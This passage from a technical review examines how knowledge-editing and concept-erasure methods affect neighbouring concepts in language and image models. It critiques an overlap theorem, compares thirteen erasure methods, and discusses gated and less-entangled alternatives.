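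Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits create a shortcut from the subject's name to the new word that largely bypasses the words between them. This is unsurprising because these editors take the key from the subject's name. A language model reads from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. Only the new output could reflect the difference, but the editor searches for an output that makes "English" more likely in both cases. Applied to "A robin does not have feathers", such an editor would strengthen the link between robins and feathers.

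This strengthens the case for teaching a replacement, such as bare skin, but even that may not change what the model treats as true. Liu and colleagues asked edited versions of Qwen2.5 whether statements of the new facts were true or false. With MEMIT on CounterFact, the model produced the new answer 93 percent of the time but judged it true only 37 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing. An edited model might therefore write that robins have bare skin but deny it when asked whether that is true.

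The old answer can also return when the text contains a reminder of it. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a sentence before the question and measured how often an edit still worked. For example, if the edit changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might mention FIBA, the international basketball federation. MEMIT edits succeeded 90.9 percent of the time with no added sentence. This fell to 72.7 percent when the sentence contained a rare word linked to the old answer, but only to 88.0 percent when the linked word was common.

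This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that a removed feature returns when the features that usually accompany it are present. Adding a sentence had little effect by itself, but adding a specific reminder of the old answer had a large effect. The comparison is not conclusive, because rare words may also change the subject's key more than common words do.

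## Is damage to neighbours unavoidable?

No published result shows that removing one feature from a concept must damage neighbouring concepts. The closest is a theorem about erasing whole concepts from image models, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026 alongside a comparison of thirteen erasure methods. They argue that if a model's internal signals for horses and donkeys overlap, thoroughly erasing horses by any method must disturb donkeys. Their experiments show a trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving similar ones. But the theorem is about changes in the model's internal signals, not damage to its pictures, and many of the "neighbours" in the experiments should have been erased along with the target.

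### The overlap theorem

The theorem treats each concept as a region in the space of the model's internal signals. Every prompt produces a signal at a chosen cross-attention layer, and this signal is a list of numbers that marks a point in the space. The points for all prompts that yield a picture of a horse make up the *activation region* of horses. Wang and colleagues widen each region by a small margin to include signals very close to those points.

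The *overlap coefficient*, κ (kappa), is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

κ = volume shared with other concepts / total volume of the target's region

Nobody can measure these volumes directly because the signals contain too many numbers, so the researchers ran 50 prompts for each concept. They counted how many of the target's points had a neighbour's point within the typical distance between two of the target's own points. The estimates were 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

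The proof makes two assumptions. First, if a signal moves by some distance, the probability that the target appears in the picture changes by at most *L* times that distance. Second, a successful erasure moves the signal of every prompt in the target's region by at least some minimum distance.

Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target with a probability of 1. Afterwards, the probability is at most ε, the remaining target rate. By the first assumption, the signal must have moved by at least (1 − ε) / *L*. Since a share κ of the region also belongs to other concepts, the proof concludes that prompts for those concepts must move too. If γ is the average movement over all prompts for other concepts, which the theorem treats as the preservation error, then:

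γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / *L*

Suppose *L* is 0.1 and the editor accepts a remaining target rate of 5 percent. The target's signals must then move by at least 9.5. The signals for other concepts must move on average by at least 7.6 if κ is 0.8, and by at least 1.9 if κ is 0.2. The target can be erased perfectly without moving the other concepts' signals only if κ is 0.

### Checking the theorem against STEREO

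STEREO is the most useful test case because it reduces the remaining target rate to nearly zero for every target, so the minimum movement should depend almost entirely on κ. It does this by training artificial words that bring the target back and then suppressing all the directions those words use.

When Wang and colleagues erased castles, the signals for neighbouring concepts moved by 75.9 on average, compared with 257.0 when they erased dogs. The movement was 3.4 times as large for dogs, whose κ is 3.3 times that of castles, so it rose almost exactly in proportion to κ.

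This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lower limit allows any amount of movement above it. The theorem predicts proportional movement only for a method that disturbs neighbours no more than it has to. The researchers argue that STEREO is such a method, because solving the formula for *L* gives nearly the same value for all five targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But their direct measurement of *L*, which compared pairs of prompts, gave 0.174, about fifty times as much. They attribute the gap to differences between parts of the signal space, though they also took the two measurements at different layers and on different scales. They have no independent value of *L* to check the size of the limit. In discussing castle, they also attribute STEREO's heavy damage to it suppressing far more than the theorem requires, which contradicts their argument that it operates at the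 limit.

The choice of layer matters as well. The κ values above come from a middle layer of the model, whereas the movements come from a later one. The researchers also estimated κ at the later layer:

| Target | κ at the middle layer | κ at the later layer | Movement of neighbours at the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0.39 | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 0.36 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 0.61 | 233.4 |
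| Bear | 0.82 | 0.91 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0.76 | 257.0 |

At the layer where the movement took place, cat overlaps with its neighbours slightly less than castle does, yet cat's neighbours moved three times as far. The estimate of κ also changes as the picture forms. For castle, it is 0.77 after 10 of the 50 steps, 0.27 after 25 and 0.20 after 40. Wang and colleagues rely on the order of the targets rather than the values. The order is more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.8 between the middle layer and the others.

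### Movement without damage

The first assumption sets an upper limit but no lower limit on how much a picture changes when its signal moves, so a signal can move a long way without making the picture worse.

Moving the neighbours' signals further did not always reduce the model's accuracy on them more. Erasing dogs with ESD moved the neighbours' signals by 235.4, nearly as far as with STEREO, but the model kept 93.5 percent of its accuracy on the neighbours after ESD and only 1.8 percent after STEREO. Erasing castles with ESD moved the neighbours' signals further than with STEREO (128.4 against 75.9), yet the model kept 83 percent of its accuracy on them, against 32 percent after STEREO. ESD removed less of the targets than STEREO did (75 percent of dogs and 88 percent of castles), but this does not explain how signals that moved so far could still produce good pictures. So even if the theorem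 is correct, it does not prove that any neighbour must lose a feature.

### Two gaps in the proof

The second assumption, that an edit's effect varies smoothly from one signal to the next, already contains much of the conclusion. Suppose the signal for "a donkey in a field" falls in the region that horses and donkeys share, and the model draws a donkey. Erasing horses does not require that signal to move, but under this assumption it must. An edit that acts on prompts for horses and leaves prompts for donkeys alone would violate the assumption.

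The first assumption also limits which prompts can be in the shared region. Two nearly identical signals must produce a horse with nearly the same probability, so a prompt that always gives a horse and one that never does must be at least 1 / *L* apart. Unless the margin around each region is large, the shared region should consist mainly of prompts that already tend to produce horses. Prompts for mares and stallions are examples, and an editor who wants to erase horses wants those prompts to change.

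The other gap is between shared volume, which κ measures as a share of the target's region, and affected prompts, which γ averages over every other concept. Suppose there are 100 other concepts with regions the same size as horse's, and only donkey overlaps with horse, covering 80 percent of horse's region, so κ is 0.8. If prompts are spread evenly over the concepts and within each region, 80 percent of the donkey prompts fall in the shared part. These are only 0.8 percent of all the prompts for other concepts, but the proof requires at least 80 percent.

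Wang and colleagues state the condition they need in an appendix and say that it holds when prompts are spread roughly evenly within each region. In the example, the prompts are spread this way, but the condition fails. The condition would be more reasonable for an average over close neighbours alone, which is what the experiments measure. That average is also more informative, because *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that accuracy over everything a model should keep can hide damage to the few examples most like the deleted ones.

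Removing feathers from robins does not have to change the output of a prompt that reliably produces a sparrow, even if the prompt's signal is close to a robin's. The theorem therefore does not rule out an edit that leaves sparrows unchanged. Such an edit could still be hard to achieve when the signals are close, especially with a method that changes the same weights for both birds.

### Thirteen methods and one trade-off

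Regardless of the proof, the experiments show how far existing methods are from a clean erasure. Wang and colleagues erased the five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and had CLIP label each new picture with one of 65 concepts. Four of the methods are new here: CPE trains small gates inside the model, EDiff retrains it to balance forgetting against retention, SEOT alters the prompt's embedding, and SLD steers the picture away from the target at each step. In the table, erasure is the percentage of pictures generated from the target's name that CLIP no longer labelled as the target. Preservation is accuracy on the neighbours as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

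| Method | Erasure | Preservation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (without castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90 percent on erasure and above 80 percent on preservation, though TRUST came closest. Twelve of them kept accuracy on unrelated concepts, such as cactus and jellyfish, above 85 percent of the original, so the damage fell mainly on the neighbours.

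Some individual results pass both thresholds. For castle, SEOT scored 98.0 on erasure and 98.2 on preservation, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1. The researchers then added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose κ values run from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested them with EDiff, ESD, SalUn and STEREO. Average preservation fell at each step as κ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. The comparison is rough because the methods erased some targets much better than others. ESD, for example, removed 97.9 percent of snakes but only 39.7 percent of trees. Its snake result, with a preservation score of 81.3, was the only one among the added targets to pass both thresholds.

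In Stable Diffusion 1.4, no result passed for any target with a κ above 0.37. The researchers' own test on a newer model, SDXL, does not have this pattern. They erased three concepts from it with ESD:

| Target in SDXL | κ | Erasure | Preservation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |

Preservation again fell as κ rose, but cat and castle both passed despite considerable overlap. Results were much worse in a third model, FLUX. ESD erased 78 to 85 percent of dogs, cats and castles, but preservation of neighbouring concepts fell to between 35.6 and 40.5, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95. The researchers could not test the role of overlap in FLUX because their estimate of κ was near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots. They also had to adapt ESD to each model, which may explain some of the difference in results.

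In FLUX, the researchers found no overlap between any of the five main targets and their neighbours at any layer they tested in the T5 text encoder. The damage to neighbours must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps the network that generates the image. Even if "robin" and "sparrow" have well-separated embeddings, editing the robin could still damage the sparrow.

Other studies have also passed both thresholds. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) suppress the target's direction, add back what it shares with similar concepts, and then clean up only the parts of the picture where traces remain. Their method erased a flower called the alpine sea holly completely and kept 82.1 percent accuracy on the other flowers. It narrowly missed the erasure threshold with the camellia (88 percent erased, 84.2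 preserved) and did less well with two dog breeds, the Chesapeake Bay retriever (84 and 79.1) and the bluetick (100 and 75.9). FADE had already passed on all nine of its breeds and species when judged by a classifier, though not when judged by people. The scores are not strictly comparable between studies, but they are evidence against the idea that no method can pass both 90 percent erasure and 80 percent preservation.

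### When the neighbours are subtypes

Some of the neighbours that Wang and colleagues used are subtypes, which should disappear with the target. All of dog's neighbours are subtypes, but the other main targets have fewer:

| Target | κ | Neighbours that are subtypes | Preservation after STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7 |
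| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |

The share of neighbours that are subtypes of the target rises in the same order as κ, so STEREO's falling scores could reflect more collateral damage, more correct erasure or both. The problem is even clearer for the added targets. Every neighbour listed for snake, fish, tree and car is a subtype, such as cobra, salmon, oak or sedan, and so are five of the seven listed for butterfly, all except moth and dragonfly. After ESD was applied to snake, the model could still draw cobras and pythons, so the method's apparent success was incomplete erasure.

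Horse also overlaps with neighbours that are not its subtypes. Taken separately, donkey covers 41 percent of horse's points, zebra 30 percent and mule 22 percent, whereas each of castle's neighbours covers only 5 to 12 percent of castle's points. Without the subtypes mare, pony, stallion and foal, horse's κ would be between 0.41 and 0.81, still well above castle's.

The cat results are the most relevant to the robin example because four of the cat's five neighbours (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) are also felines, just as sparrows and robins are both birds. AdvUnlearn erased every cat and preserved 72.4 percent of the accuracy on the neighbours. ESD preserved 87.4 percent but erased only 66 percent of the cats. The older model therefore still shows a trade-off between erasing cats and preserving their neighbours, although ESD largely avoided it in SDXL.

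### When the target returns from context

The theorem requires the target rate to be low for every prompt, including prompts that describe things associated with the target without naming it. Wang and colleagues tested these prompts separately, because a model that no longer responds to "horse" may still draw one in a scene where horses are common. Before any edit, CLIP detected the target in 58.7 percent of the pictures from these prompts. This fell to 27.6 percent after SAeUron, 24.5 percent after SEOT, 3.5 percent after STEREO and 0.5 percent after SLD.

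Stopping the target from returning often reduces accuracy on the neighbours, but some methods do better than others on both measures. UCE let the target return in 10.5 percent of the pictures and preserved 88.6 percent of the accuracy on the neighbours, while SAeUron did worse on both.

These results make it more plausible that a robin's feathers would return when a prompt mentions features or surroundings that usually go with them. But the results concern whole animals rather than single features, and the researchers did not control for how far the prompts moved the signal. Some of the apparent returns may also be cases where the edit never reached the context. For example, a method that changes only the response to "horse" may leave the link between racetracks and horses unchanged.

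Someone removing feathers could tolerate a few in unusual scenes. Accepting a remaining rate of 30 percent rather than zero would lower the theorem's minimum movement by 30 percent. This option is less useful for copyrighted or explicit material, which a developer may need to be absent in every context.

### Sparing what the target shares

One way to protect neighbours is to remove only what distinguishes the target from them. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that earlier methods remove too much because the direction for a target also contains structure that other concepts need. The direction for the cartoon dog Snoopy, for instance, includes features common to all cartoon characters. Their method, CARE, replaces the target's direction *t* with:

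*d* = (*R* + *γI*)⁻¹ *t*

*R* summarises the signals of a few concepts to keep, as *C* summarises other subjects in ROME. *R* reduces the parts of *t* that those concepts share, while *I* leaves a direction unchanged. Increasing *γ*, a setting unrelated to the preservation error above, favours complete erasure over preservation.

Upman and colleagues compared CARE with AdaVD, a similar method that removes the original direction. When they erased Snoopy, CARE did better at both erasure and preservation. Its pictures matched Snoopy's name less closely, with a CLIP score of 19.4 against AdaVD's 20.3, and it changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less, with a score of 4.4 against 5.7. However, when both characters were targets, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD.

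This approach is unsuited to removing a shared feature. Robins and sparrows both have feathers, so a method that spares shared structure would tend to keep the robin's feathers and remove its red breast instead.

### Acting only on some inputs

Another approach removes shared structure only when the model is processing the target. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *SCOPE* that methods which treat all inputs alike face a limit, and avoided it by making the edit depend on the input. They worked with classifiers that recognise objects, faces or voices, not with models that generate pictures.

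A classifier turns each input into a signal *z*, from which a final layer calculates a score for every class. A fixed eraser applies the same projection to every signal, leaving *z* − *Pz*, where *Pz* is the erased part. If the scores for other classes also depend on the erased directions, they change too. The smallest possible disturbance is:

Σ cos²*θ*ᵢ × *ρ*ᵢ

Each *θ*ᵢ is an angle between the directions that the eraser must remove and those that the remaining classes use, and *ρ*ᵢ measures how strongly the remaining classes' scores depend on the corresponding direction. If all the angles are 90 degrees, the disturbance is zero. The formula explained 93 to 100 percent of the variance in the disturbance that Cai and colleagues measured across five sets of images or recordings.

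The limit concerns the directions that distinguish the forgotten classes from one another, so it applies only when someone removes at least two classes. It says nothing about removing the robin alone. The way around it is more relevant. Their method, SCOPE, adds a gate:

*z* − *g*(*z*) *Pz*

The gate *g*(*z*) is close to 1 when the highest score among the classes to forget exceeds the highest score among the classes to keep, and close to 0 when it is clearly lower. An input from a class to keep therefore passes through almost unchanged, even if its signal contains a large part of what the eraser removes.

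The earlier example of a single linear layer shows why this helps. The robin's key was (2, 1), the sparrow's (2, −1) and the teapot's (0, −2). No pair of weights could give them feather values of 0, 10 and 0, but a gate that applies the smallest edit only when the second number is positive can. It changes the robin's value to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged.

In one test, Cai and colleagues removed ten speakers from a voice classifier, then trained a new classifier on the edited signals to see what information remained. The new classifier recognised none of the removed speakers with or without the gate, but the gate raised accuracy on the other speakers from 80.9 to 92.4 percent. When the researchers kept the gate but erased random directions, accuracy on the other speakers was 92.1 percent, but the new classifier recognised the removed speakers 89.4 percent of the time. The gate thus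 protects the other classes, but successful removal depends on which directions are erased. In the hardest case, the gate raised accuracy on the remaining classes by 32.7 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues say their theorem covers any erasure method, including those that act while the model runs. Their second assumption can fail for a gate, because a gate can change a horse's signal and leave a similar donkey's signal alone. SCOPE has not been tested on an image model, so it does not disprove the theorem for those models. It does show that an edit need not damage both of two overlapping concepts, provided that something can tell them apart.

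Damage then comes from the gate's errors. If it opens for a sparrow, the sparrow loses its feathers, and if it stays closed for a robin, the robin keeps them. The gate would treat two identical signals the same way unless it also used other information, such as the words of the prompt.

Some image methods, such as *Semantic Surgery* (2025), change the signal from the prompt only if they detect the target there. If they detect nothing, every other concept stays unchanged, so the risk to prompts that do not involve the target is no greater than the chance of a false detection. But Semantic Surgery's detector relies on similarity and can miss a target that appears under another name. Dai and colleagues found that subtypes and other variants survived about 30 percent of the time with Semantic Surgery. Their own version, which also looks up relations between words in a dictionary, reduced this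 to 10 percent, but it needed a special rule so that erasing mammals would not also remove baseball bats. A detector for robins could have the same trouble with "redbreast" and "Robin Hood" that EmbEdit had.

Even a perfect gate could protect only the sparrow concept, not the robin's other features. Erasing a whole class only requires making it unrecognisable, but removing feathers from the robin concept would still require a direction for feathers alone.

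### Training models with less overlap

All the studies so far compare targets or methods within existing models. They cannot show that overlap causes the damage, because dogs and castles differ in many other ways. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained six language models on the same Wikipedia text, varying how entangled biology was with everything else, and then tried to remove the biology from each.

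Each model had 254 million parameters. The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads. In special training steps, articles about biology changed only this part. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the part off so that the model learned to work without it. The special steps made up the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training in every model but one, which had none. More special training separated biology further from other subjects, according to three measures of distance between the models' signals.

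The researchers then applied three removal methods to every model. WGA makes the model worse at predicting biology text while training it on other text. RMU pushes the internal signals for biology in random directions and holds the other signals in place. WDR trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values. To compare the models fairly, they measured how much the prediction error on other subjects had risen when the error on biology had risen by 0.4.

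At that point, with WGA and RMU, the least entangled models had about a quarter of the damage of the most entangled one. With WDR, the damage was only 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, are more like the sparrow, and the removal methods did nothing to protect them. With WGA, damage to these subjects was again about four times lower in the least entangled models. With WDR, the models ranked in the same order but the error ranges overlapped, and with RMU there was no clear order.

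This is the best evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, because the data and the removal methods were the same for every model. But the special training may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it was designed to concentrate biology in a small part of the network, which might make biology easier to remove even if its signals overlapped with others just as much. The six models also fell into two groups, with a large gap between 40 and 60 percent special training, so the experiment provides less evidence about intermediate levels than the number of models suggests.

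If the result carries over to features, the damage from removing a robin's feathers depends partly on how the developer trained the model, not only on the editor's skill. The experiment separated one broad subject that the researchers had chosen before training. Doing the same for every feature of every bird would be much harder and might remove the benefit of learning shared features. A model that stored feathers separately for each species would be easier to edit, but would be less likely to predict feathers on a bird that was rare in its training data.
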